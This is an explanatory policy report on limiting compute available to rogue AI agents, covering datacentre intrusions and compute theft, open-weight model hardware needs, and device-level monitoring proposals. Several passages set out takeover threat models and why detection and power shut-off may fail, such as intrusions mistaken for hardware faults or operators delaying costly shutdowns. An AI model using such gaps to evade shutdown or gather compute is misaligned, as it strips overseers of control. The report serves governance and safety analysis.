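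AI servers have also become targets. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had spent seven months targeting servers that ran a popular AI framework, and had used some of the stolen capacity to mine cryptocurrency. Two months later another security company, Sysdig, reported that thieves were using stolen cloud accounts to run commercial AI models at the owners' expense. It estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 960 chips for the day, though the price of a commercial model covers much more than the chips.

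These cases are closer to the feared takeover than the Hugging Face breach was, because the intruders wanted computing power and got it, in some cases for months. But they mostly got into individual customers' accounts or badly protected servers, and the provider kept control of the datacentre. The supercomputers are the closest to an exception, but their operators switched them off.

There seems to be no publicly known case of intruders taking over most of a large AI datacentre, let alone holding it unnoticed. That is mildly reassuring, but companies do not report everything. IAPS notes that most AI companies have no duty to report incidents, and that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023. The known cases suggest that rogue users are more likely to collect small amounts of compute from many careless owners than to seize one huge site. A thousand thefts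 of sixteen chips each would let them run as many agents as a typical new datacentre could.

### AI that finds flaws and AI that repairs them

AI makes it faster to find software flaws and work out how to exploit them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from discovering a flaw to confirming a way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. An operator who installs patches once a month was reasonably safe at the 2022 pace but no longer is.

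Operators can use the same models to find the flaws before attackers do. While reviewing the July breach, OpenAI's models found further flaws in software involved in it, and the company reported them to the vendor. The owners of the largest datacentres either build the best closed models or can buy access to them, so they can search their own systems with better tools than someone who relies on a downloaded model. This lead lasts a few months and helps only if they repair the flaws in that time. It gives them no advantage over their own newest models, which are the ones that might misbehave inside the company.

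Formal verification could give defenders a more lasting advantage. A formal proof establishes that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, not just the inputs someone has tested, and a computer can check each step. Verification used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it found along the way. Anthropic worked on this with a partner company, Theorem.

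If formal proofs of software correctness become easy to produce, they will help most with the small, critical programs that the rest of a datacentre's security depends on. RAND's design for highly secure datacentres already relies on formal methods for its most important components, and keeps those components simple so that engineers can verify them.

However, a proof covers only the claim being proved. One of Anthropic's examples shows that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error, provided that they run a single thread and the input stays below a set size. The 123 libraries are a small part of what Guo and Tomlinson describe as a vast ecosystem of datacentre software, which includes drivers, schedulers, storage systems and management tools. A proof about software also cannot prevent a company from giving access to the wrong people. In April 2026 an unauthorised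 group used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach its restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

AI will probably widen the security gap between datacentres over the next few years. Large owners with good models and enough staff can repair their software quickly and verify the most important parts. Small providers that are slow to install updates will face better attackers while their own defences stay much the same. Keeping rogue compute low depends on nearly every owner, so how much AI-assisted repair helps may depend on the slow providers.

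### Attacks on the controls themselves

Some of the controls proposed for datacentres would create new targets. If one authority can switch off chips worldwide, an intruder in its systems might be able to do the same. Thiergart warns more generally that every addition to a system gives attackers more to exploit, and IAPS points out that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems.

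The danger depends on what the control can do. An attacker who seized a remote shut-off could commit sabotage on an enormous scale by stopping chips, but could not use it to run AI agents. If chips needed licences to run, an attacker who could issue them might keep smuggled chips running, but those chips would have run anyway without a licensing system. A takeover requires a system that can assign work to chips, which every cloud provider already has, whether or not a government regulates it. The objection is therefore a better reason to keep regulators' systems simple and unable to start work on anyone's chips than to have no controls, unless the risk of a mass shutdown outweighs the benefit of having them.

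The usual reply to fears of a takeover is that the operator can cut the power. Sastry and colleagues relied on a similar idea when they expected owners to expel intruders easily after detecting them. Even a very capable model can't run on a chip without electricity, and staff can disconnect the power or the network by hand if they no longer trust their software. This makes a model in a datacentre easier to stop than one running on an unknown number of private machines.

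But someone has to notice the intrusion first. Intruders who took over most of a datacentre would displace paying customers, who would complain within hours. Theft of a small share of the computing power is harder to detect. Guo and Tomlinson point out that AI datacentres are so large and fast that monitoring them for anomalies in real time is very difficult, and that hardware fails daily or even hourly. Staff may therefore mistake an intrusion for another fault. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also doubts that existing security monitoring can keep up with AI workloads.

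The operator must also be willing to act. At $2 per chip-hour, shutting down 16,000 chips costs about $770,000 a day in lost rent, and an interruption can disrupt a customer's weeks-long training run. The Foundation for American Innovation lists lost computing time among the factors that complicate a decision to contain an intrusion. The cost is small compared with the damage from a confirmed takeover, but it is a lot to pay every time an operator suspects one. Operators can reduce it by isolating only the affected machines, if they can identify them. Without a federal agency in charge, an American operator would probably make the decision alone, at least until governments took emergency measures against a spreading system.

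Cutting the power stops the intruders from using the chips but does not undo what they have already done. If an operator delayed this for a day to avoid losing $770,000, the intruders would get 384,000 chip-hours, about three-quarters of what the campaign against 100,000 systems would need.

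## How much can released models do outside large datacentres?

Staff can cut the power to a datacentre, but no one can cut it to every home computer and private server room. A good home computer can run models that score about as well on standard benchmarks as the best closed models of six to twelve months earlier. The largest open-weight models need far more hardware, but a well-funded group could own enough to run them without renting from a compute provider.

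### Memory first, then speed

To answer at a usable speed, a computer has to keep all of a model's weights in fast memory. Engineers can store each weight with more or fewer bits (binary digits), and eight bits make a byte, so

*memory in bytes* = *parameters* × *bits per parameter* / 8

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB of memory, and one with 30 billion needs about 15 GB. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top graphics card for home computers, has 32 GB.

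Real models need a little more than the formula gives, because engineers keep some parts at higher precision. In *Qwen3.6-27B*, the programmer Willison (2026) tried out a compressed 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen team that took up 16.8 GB, compared with the 13.5 GB the formula gives.

The computer also needs memory for a record of the text the model has processed. In 2025 Epoch AI allowed about 7 GB for a record of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for other software, and concluded that an RTX 5090 could hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. A record of 20,000 tokens would take about 16 GB, leaving room for only 25 billion parameters by the same arithmetic.

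Newer designs have relaxed that limit. In Qwen3.8-27B, which Qwen released in August 2026, only 16 of the 64 layers keep a record that grows with the text. Based on the dimensions on the model's page, a record of 262,144 tokens would take about 8.6 GB at one byte per number. The compressed model and this record should fit together on one RTX 5090.

A model's speed depends mostly on how fast the processor can read from memory, because the processor has to read every weight it uses for each token it writes. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model with 38 GB of weights. Apple's M4 Max chip reads 400 GB a second, so it can write 10 or 11 tokens a second. An H100 reads 3,350 GB a second and can write about 90, but it costs twenty times as much and draws forty times the power. Ten tokens a second is enough for a conversation, but an agent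 would need 28 hours to write a million tokens.

A model that doesn't fit in the graphics card's memory runs much more slowly. In *Silicon Showdown*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090. Compressed to about 3 bits per parameter, the model fitted on the card and generated 46.5 tokens a second. At about 4 bits, a quarter of the model had to stay in the computer's main memory, and the speed fell to 2.3 tokens a second. The card reads its own memory at about 1,800 GB a second, but its connection to main memory carries only 32 to 64 GB a second.

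The owner of such a card must therefore choose between a slow model and a heavily compressed one that reasons less well. Apple's computers avoid some of this problem because their processors share one large memory. An M3 Ultra with 96 GB of memory ran the 4-bit version at 13.1 tokens a second, and some Apple machines have up to 512 GB.

### Hosting the largest open-weight models

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model page lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes by the formula. *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, gives the actual download size as 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot trained the model to work at 4 bits, so the download already includes the easiest compression.

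Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts, called experts, of which only a few are used for each token. It uses 104 billion parameters per token, so the chips read about 52 GB each time instead of the full 1.4 terabytes. This makes the model faster but does not reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may use different experts. 爱范儿 calculated that holding the weights would take at least 25 Mac minis with 64 GB each, but doubted that they could run the model at a usable speed because the connections between them are slow.

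Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips. In *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型*, the Chinese outlet 字母榜 (2026) prices 64 Nvidia B200 chips at 25.6 million yuan (about $3.7 million). In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, 快刀青衣 (2026) estimates that the hardware would cost just over 17 million yuan ($2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts. Neither price includes a suitable room or staff.

The recommendation is well above the minimum. Sixty-four B200s have about 12 terabytes of memory, while 字母榜 estimates that the model needs a little over 2 terabytes. The extra chips help a company serve many users at once. Someone who wanted to run only a few copies could presumably use fewer chips.

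The other leading open models are easier to host. 字母榜 reports that GLM-5.2 runs on one server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro needs sixteen. GLM-5.3 is the same size as GLM-5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it should need the same hardware.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits, by the formula | Typical hardware | Reported hardware cost |
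|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | One RTX 5090 | Under $2,500 in 2025 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 8 H200s | About $270,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 16 H200s | About $540,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 64 AI chips | $2.4 million to $3.7 million |

At these costs, most individuals could not afford the largest models, but a successful criminal group or a small state could. At the invented rate of 50 agents per eight chips, 64 chips could run 400 agents. The chips would draw 45 kilowatts, about a 440th of the capacity of a typical new datacentre, so a government looking for unusual electricity use would probably miss them. A registry of AI chips would be more likely to reveal them, because the group would have to get the chips from someone.

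Renting is much cheaper for occasional use. Sixty-four chips at $2 per chip-hour cost $128 an hour, and 快刀青衣 quotes Moonshot's own service at $15 per million output tokens. As long as most people rent to use the strongest open models, customer checks can cover them, but those checks do not apply to someone who runs Qwen3.8-27B at home.

### How long frontier performance takes to reach a home computer

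Epoch AI measured this lag in August 2025. It calculated the largest model that would fit on the best home graphics card of the time, at 4 bits per parameter, and collected the scores of the best open models below that size. For each of four measures, it fitted one trend line to these models' scores and another to the scores of the best models of any size, then averaged the time between the two lines.

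The lag was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis' index, which combines several tests. It was 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro and 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, which are both sets of difficult exam questions. These three results are not independent, since the index included both sets of questions. The lag was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

The true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. The published scores also probably come from uncompressed models, while a home user would have to run a compressed one. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the lag between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, though faulty hosting of the open models may explain part of the difference. If the same correction applied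 to home computers, the lag would be one to two years.

By contrast, one assumption lengthens the estimated lag. Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely on the card, but a user who accepts slower output can run a larger one. Epoch AI expected that including larger models would shorten the lag only modestly.

The measurement is now sixteen months old but is still the latest of its kind on Epoch AI's list of research on open models. Newer results suggest that the lag has not grown. In August 2026, Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that Qwen3.8-27B was only one point behind GLM-5.2, a model 28 times as large that had come out two months earlier. At an engineering conference that year, Osman (2026) had forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. Qwen3.8-27B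 already almost meets that forecast on this index.

Qwen compared its small model with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from early 2026. The small model scored 73.0 to Opus's 78.2 on a test of command-line work, and 30.8 to 40.0 on difficult academic questions. It scored higher than Opus, 61.7 to 53.4, on a coding test called SWE-bench Pro, but that comparison was not fair because Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own model and used Anthropic's published score for Opus.

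The small model compares less well with the best open models on long coding tasks. It scored 42.2 on DeepSWE, while Kimi K3 scored 67.5. A rogue user with a single home graphics card can therefore run a model that comes close to the best open model on many short tasks but is a clearly weaker agent on long ones.

### Why the boundary keeps moving

Several kinds of progress make more capable models affordable on the same budget. Chips get cheaper for a given speed and amount of memory. Better algorithms produce more ability from the same amount of training, and compression makes the trained model smaller. Distillation transfers part of a large model's ability to a small one without repeating the large model's training.

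Distillation explains much of the enthusiasm for running models at home. According to 爱范儿, most people who said they were running DeepSeek-R1 on their own machines were running one of the distilled versions that DeepSeek published with it, which had 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, rather than the full model, which had 671 billion. Moonshot has not published similar versions of Kimi K3, but other developers can distil it by training small models on its outputs.

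Estimates of the overall pace differ because they measure different things:

- Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Part of the fall comes from competition between sellers, which cuts the price but not the compute.
- *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that accuracy per unit of power rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025 for models small enough to run locally, or about 2.3-fold a year. This understates progress, because accuracy cannot rise above 100%.

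To see what such rates imply, suppose that a model needs *G* times as much compute as a home computer has, and that the requirement for the same ability falls by a factor of *r* each year. The gap closes after *t* years, where

*t* = log *G* / log *r*

A hundredfold gap that shrinks threefold a year closes in about 4.2 years. It closes in 2.6 years at sixfold a year and in two years at tenfold. The same calculation applies to memory. Kimi K3 needs a little over 2 terabytes, about 64 times the 32 GB on an RTX 5090, and at the threefold rate that gap would close in 3.8 years.

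Within two months, Qwen3.8-27B matched GLM-5.2, a model 28 times its size, at least on one index. Most of the saving was in memory. GLM-5.2 is a mixture of experts that uses about 39 billion parameters for each token, while Qwen3.8-27B uses all 27 billion of its own, so the computation per token fell by less than a third. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* page also describes the model as slow and expensive for its size, with an average of almost 29 minutes per task. Small models like this let people move work from datacentres to their own machines, but they do not necessarily greatly reduce the compute each agent needs.

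The limit on the number of rogue agents depends on the compute each agent needs, and it weakens over time as that requirement falls. At the invented rate, ten thousand agents need 1,600 chips today. If the requirement fell fivefold a year, which is the lower end of the range in *The Price of Progress*, 64 chips would be enough in two years. A group could then run ten thousand agents of today's ability on the cluster that Moonshot now recommends for Kimi K3, and any rule written for customers with thousands of chips would not cover that group.

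Ansari cites another researcher, Alexander, who argues that highly capable open-weight models have made control at the compute chokepoint partly obsolete. "Partly" is accurate because home computers already supply enough compute for advice or an attack on a single target, but efficiency gains would have to continue for years before a small group could run ten million capable agents.

### New abilities from old weights

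A model's abilities can also grow after its release. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its model page, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The DeepSWE score rose from 46.2 to 66.9. On ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, up from 29 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai writes that hacking ability developed "faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training.

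The hacking gains matter outside benchmarks too. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which would rent an eight-chip server for less than three days at $2 per chip-hour.

Smaller models have improved just as quickly. Qwen reports that the April 2026 version of its 27-billion-parameter model scored 13.3 on DeepSWE and the August version scored 42.2. Both versions need about the same amount of memory, so someone who bought a suitable graphics card in April could run a much better agent on it four months later.

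Safety tests at release measure only what developers have got a model to do so far. A government that decided GLM-5.2 was safe enough to publish in June would have had little warning of what the same base model could do after more training. Better software around a model can also increase what it can do, without any further training. Ansari points out that a modest model can become a powerful agent once it has tools and a lasting memory.

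A rogue group with a few home computers could not have produced GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2, so controls on datacentres offer some protection here, as they do for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the group doesn't need to do that work if a legitimate company does it and publishes the result. The controls offer less protection for small models, because training them further takes fewer chips.

### Access and performance since 2023

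In 2023, Pilz and colleagues illustrated the access and performance effects with developers of different sizes. As training becomes more efficient, the largest investor reaches a new ability first. A developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, and by then the largest investor has moved well ahead. The leading companies would therefore usually discover a dangerous ability first, and society would have some time to prepare before it spread.

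The order has mostly held, but access has spread by a shorter route than in the model, where a developer with a moderate budget had to train its own AI system. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro avoids that cost. The time to prepare therefore depends on how soon another developer publishes a comparable system and how soon someone then makes a version that runs on ordinary hardware. Each step has recently taken months.

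The performance effect has also continued. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew faster, by a factor of 4.6 in a year. Home users now have models that would have been the best available a year or two ago, while the largest companies can run several times as many agents as last year, using better models.

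### Computers linked over the internet

People can also combine many small machines. Whether that works depends on how often the machines have to exchange data.

A large model runs very slowly when split across home computers. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, which would just fit on 49 graphics cards with 32 GB each. If every token had to pass through all 49 cards in turn, and we assume a typical internet delay of 20 milliseconds per step, each token would take about a second. Commercial services generate about 40 Kimi K3 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis figures cited in *GLM-5.3*. Handling many requests at once would raise the computers' total output, but each agent would still be slow.

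The internet is much less of an obstacle for small models, because each computer can hold a complete copy. A group with a thousand suitable home computers could therefore run at least a thousand agents with almost no loss of efficiency.

Training over the internet is possible on a modest scale. In late 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² FLOP by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), roughly a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. The participants used datacentre chips, so this is weak evidence that home computers could train a strong model. Larger distributed projects have had two years to develop since then, but they would still have to exchange updates over connections far slower than those inside a datacentre.

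### Home computers compared with datacentres

One good home graphics card can run roughly one agent, and perhaps several. UK AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent needs about a billion tokens to do a week of skilled human work. When Artificial Analysis tested Qwen3.8-27B, the model wrote only about 1.3 tokens for every hundred it read. At that ratio, the agent would write about 13 million of the billion tokens. This would take less than two and a half days, plus reading time, at the 64 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured for the hosted model. An RTX 5090 should match that speed, since it could read the compressed weights about a hundred times a second. The model would fail at many week-long tasks, so this estimates only how much work it could attempt.

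Ten thousand such cards would cost about $25 million at the 2025 price, close to the $28 million cost of renting 1,600 AI chips for a year. The rented chips could run stronger models. Using the cards would leave no record with a compute provider, though buying that many would be hard to hide.

Together, the world's home computers have a lot of computing power. Suppose 100 million of them have a graphics card like one of the cheaper laptop models that Javat and Kazakov tested, with 6 GB of memory and a reading speed of 192 GB a second. They would equal about 5.7 million H100s in reading speed, which matters most for inference. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s for AI by the end of 2025, but that figure is based on arithmetic speed, so the comparison is very rough.

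No rogue user would control more than a small part of this. Even 1% of the hypothetical total would be a million computers, most of them hacked, with a combined reading speed equal to that of 57,000 H100s. Each could hold a model of at most about 8 billion parameters, which would be a much weaker agent than Qwen3.8-27B. Many would also be switched off or busy with their owners' work for much of the day.

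## Would personal devices have to be monitored?

Controls on datacentres do not affect a model running on a home computer. If such a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, governments might seem to need to monitor home computers too. Few people defend this conclusion, and it is more often raised as a warning about where restrictions on open-weight models would lead. Device-level monitoring means using software to check which models a personal computer or phone holds or runs. The software could block a forbidden model, report the owner, or both.

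### When the conclusion follows

Personal devices would have to be monitored only if dangerous models fit on home computers and one such computer, or a few, could cause harm so grave that punishing the culprit afterwards is no remedy. There would also have to be no good way to stop the harm between the model's answer and the damage.

Sastry and colleagues judge all controls on compute by how serious the harm could be. Governments usually prefer to fine or punish people after they have done harm, but the paper argues that controls in advance are justified when the damage would be too large for anyone to pay for, as with catastrophes and some threats to national security.

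Most harms from released models fail at least one of these tests. A model on a home computer can write scam messages, but the money has to pass through banks, which can block the payment. It can attack a company's network, but the company can repair the flaws and restore its files. Ten million capable agents might do enough damage, but they need far more hardware than a rogue user could gather from people's homes. Advice on engineering a pathogen comes closest to passing every test, because it takes very little compute and could contribute to a great many deaths. The argument for monitoring then depends on whether anyone can still stop the weapon maker after the model has answered.

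Monitoring is controversial when it works against the owner's wishes, but the owner of a hacked home computer is a victim and would want to know about the hack. Antivirus programs already scan files on many home computers for the owner's benefit, and their makers could add a check for AI models that the owner did not install. This check would not have to report anything to a government.

### Proposals, from datacentres to people

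Sastry and colleagues would confine controls to industrial-scale computing. They estimate that AI chips for datacentres made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Rules for those chips could not reliably cover the hardware needed to run a few copies of a small model, and Sastry and colleagues expect other policies to fill that gap. They also warn that home and AI computing may become harder to separate, in which case governments may have to rely more on tools other than compute governance.

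*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much lower threshold. Its draft treaty, written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses humans. Every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed or memory would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

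The memory limit works out at 1,280 GB, the combined memory of forty RTX 5090 graphics cards. A cluster able to hold Kimi K3 in its chips' memory would exceed the limit, but a server with eight H200s, which can run GLM-5.3, has about 1,130 GB and would fall below it. Scher and colleagues say the threshold might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, which would cover that server but no ordinary home computer.

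Scher and colleagues chose the number with training in mind, since sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount above which the treaty would prohibit a training run. The treaty would let people go on using existing AI, so it isn't meant to stop them from running a released model. Scher and colleagues also doubt that inspectors could enforce a much lower threshold. They think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

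Other writers want controls in the hardware. Ansari cites Gomes, who argues that restricting access to open-weight models moves the risk elsewhere unless governments also regulate the hardware. One public proposal would stop graphics processors from loading a model without a safety certificate, much as a web browser warns users about a site without a valid security certificate. This check would not have to report anyone, so it would be less intrusive than a scan.

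But nobody knows how to certify that a model is safe. The proposal's fallback is to certify that a copy is the developer's unmodified original. As on rented servers, this would block harmless adaptations as well as harmful ones, though limiting the rule to the most capable models would reduce the problem. Chip makers would also have to agree to sell a less useful product, and the cards people already own might never get the check.

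In 2021 Nvidia tried something simpler, selling graphics cards that detected a common kind of cryptocurrency mining and roughly halved its speed, so that more cards would be left for gamers. Within weeks the company accidentally released software that removed the limit on one of the cards, and by 2022 miners had programs that restored full speed. Mining repeats one known calculation, so it is much easier to recognise than a dangerous AI model.

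The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described the most extreme form of monitoring. His 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis is that technological progress may eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become much better at preventing it. For example, someone might discover an easy way to destroy a city with materials anyone can buy.

Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" as a response, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of the world's economic output.

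Bostrom discusses the panopticon as a possibility but does not recommend it. The forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticised it as though it were his remedy for everything. After a reader objected, its author admitted that some of the wording was loose and agreed that Bostrom gives a reason for such surveillance that other reasons might outweigh.

Bostrom's panopticon also differs from device-level monitoring because it would look for dangerous acts rather than model files. It would catch someone assembling a weapon whether or not AI had helped, and the officers would not need to know which models were on that person's computer. So even if his argument is sound, it supports that kind of surveillance more directly than it supports searching people's devices.

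### What happened when others tried to police private files

Copyright owners have spent more than twenty years trying to stop people from copying music and films at home. Between 2003 and 2008 the American record industry took legal action against about 35,000 people, then ended the campaign. France set up an agency, Hadopi, that sent millions of warnings to internet subscribers. In roughly its first decade it cost the state about €82 million and led to about €87,000 in fines. Piracy is still common, and cheap legal streaming probably did more to reduce it than enforcement did.

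Copies of a released model spread in much the same way. A government trying to prevent mass deaths could justify more effort than a record company, so it might have more success in stopping them. But it would also need to do much better, because a single engineered pandemic would be a disaster, whereas a record company can make a good profit while millions of people break the rules. File-sharing is also easier for investigators to detect than running a model at home, because it involves sending data to strangers, who can observe it.

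Detecting child sexual abuse images is closer to device-level monitoring. Companies compute a fingerprint of each image and compare it with a list of fingerprints from confirmed images. The fingerprint is designed to stay much the same when someone resizes or compresses the image. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection charity, calls this technology effective and privacy-preserving, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community. Fingerprint matching helps companies find known images, but the material is still widely available in most countries despite severe penalties.

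Scanning for models would be harder to justify than scanning for abuse images. Almost nobody has a lawful reason to keep an abuse image, so a correct match is strong evidence of a crime, whereas one for Kimi K3.1 Pro would show only that someone had downloaded a popular and legal model.

Scanning devices for AI models would also be technically harder than scanning them for images. An image looks much the same after resizing, so a fingerprint can still match it. A little fine-tuning can make a model behave very differently while barely changing most of its weights. People fine-tune and compress models for ordinary reasons, and the result may be harmless or may have lost its safeguards. To tell which, a scanner would have to assess what the model can do, which specialists find difficult even with weeks of testing.

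In August 2021 Apple announced an image scanner for personal devices, but never released it. iPhones would have compared photos with a list of known abuse images before uploading them to Apple's storage service. Apple's staff would have reviewed an account only after about thirty matches, and the company estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at one in a trillion per year.

Civil-liberties groups and security researchers objected that governments could demand additions to the list. Within two weeks, researchers also produced pairs of different images with the same fingerprint. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning could create new openings for data thieves and lead to broader surveillance.

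Few companies were better placed than Apple to make such a system work, because Apple controls the phone, its operating system and the storage service. The plan covered only photos being uploaded to Apple's servers. A search for AI models would have to include files that never leave the device, on computers from many manufacturers, some running operating systems that no single company controls.

Apple does have a milder feature, Communication Safety, which warns children about nude images on the device itself. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, wondered whether it would satisfy the scanning rules then under discussion in Europe. A reader thought it would not, because it protects children from nude images, while the European rules are meant to catch adults who share images of abuse. Designers of a device-level check for AI models would also have to choose between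 warning users and reporting them, and only reporting would help against someone with harmful aims who ignored the warning.

### The EU's message-scanning law in December 2026

The European Union has debated scanning private messages since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that critics call "Chat Control". The original proposal covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. A provider can search such messages only through client-side scanning, which checks the content on the user's device before encryption or after decryption. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the requirement that providers scan everyone's messages.

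A temporary exemption from EU privacy rules lets providers scan messages that are not end-to-end encrypted, if they choose to. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo use it. The exemption lapsed in April 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *EU einig bei «Chatkontrolle»* (2026), and in July the EU restored it until 2028, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

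Talks on permanent rules are continuing. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, describes the main dispute as whether services may choose to scan all their users or must scan only suspects. The Council wants voluntary scanning. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the European Parliament insists on targeted searches approved by a judge. At least nine governments want providers to be free to look for new images and adults grooming children, as well as known images.

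By June the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but this is no longer certain. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption, according to a document leaked on 1 December. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning. Breyer (2026), a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators are due to meet again on 8 December.

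After more than four years, the EU has still not agreed to scan encrypted messages for images that are illegal to possess. A law to search private computers for legal software would be much harder to pass, at least until a catastrophe changed people's minds. It would also go further, because the European dispute is about messages between people, and a model running at home need not send any.

### Objections to monitoring, and Bostrom's reply

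A list of the models on someone's computer may reveal little about that person. But the same model can help a student or a poisoner, so a monitor would have to read what they typed to tell them apart, and people ask AI systems about their illnesses, debts and marriages. In 2021 a group of cryptography and security researchers argued that client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's own device, amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices.

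False alarms would be a worse problem on personal devices than at compute providers, because the people the monitor is meant to find are much rarer among device owners. Suppose it covered 100 million home computers and one owner in a million had murderous aims, which Bostrom regards as a plausible minimum for the share of people who would destroy a city if they easily could. If the monitor caught all 100 of them and wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the other owners each year, the police would get about 100,000 false alarms, or a thousand for every real case. Bostrom imagines that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept the imprisonment of a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If the police arrested everyone this monitor flagged, they would arrest ten times that many innocent people per plotter.

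Governments could also abuse the system. Software that finds forbidden models could also find forbidden documents if someone added them to the list, and Bostrom concedes that better surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. Supporters could reply that courts should approve each search and that the software should report only whether it found a match. These safeguards would help in countries with independent courts, but other governments could use the same technology without them. Even with good safeguards, people who did not trust them might become less willing to experiment or express unpopular opinions.

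A monitor would need deep access to every device, so a flaw in it could endanger all of them at once. In July 2024, CrowdStrike, a reputable security company, accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty software update. An attacker who gained control of a compulsory monitor could do much more damage and could also read private files.

The monitoring would also have to be worldwide. A person in a country without it could run the same model, and a pathogen released there would spread to other countries. Bostrom argues that if one malicious act could start a pandemic that killed billions, the world could not tolerate even one state that refused to monitor its citizens. People in the first countries to adopt monitoring would therefore lose their privacy immediately, but much of the benefit would depend on every other country joining, and people who planned carefully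 would be the most likely to escape notice.

Bostrom replies that there may be no milder option. Threats of punishment do not deter someone who doesn't mind being caught, and controlling materials fails if the ingredients are already everywhere. Some of his critics would rather reduce the number of people who want mass destruction, for instance through deradicalisation. Bostrom thinks that halving their number might reduce the risk from such a technology by only 5% or 10%, because very few people might be enough to cause such destruction.

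The forum essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and questions whether technological development has to continue. The first objection is weak if the technology is destructive enough, since one person in a million is still about 8,000 people worldwide. The second is stronger in principle, but stopping development would offer little protection against models that are already public.

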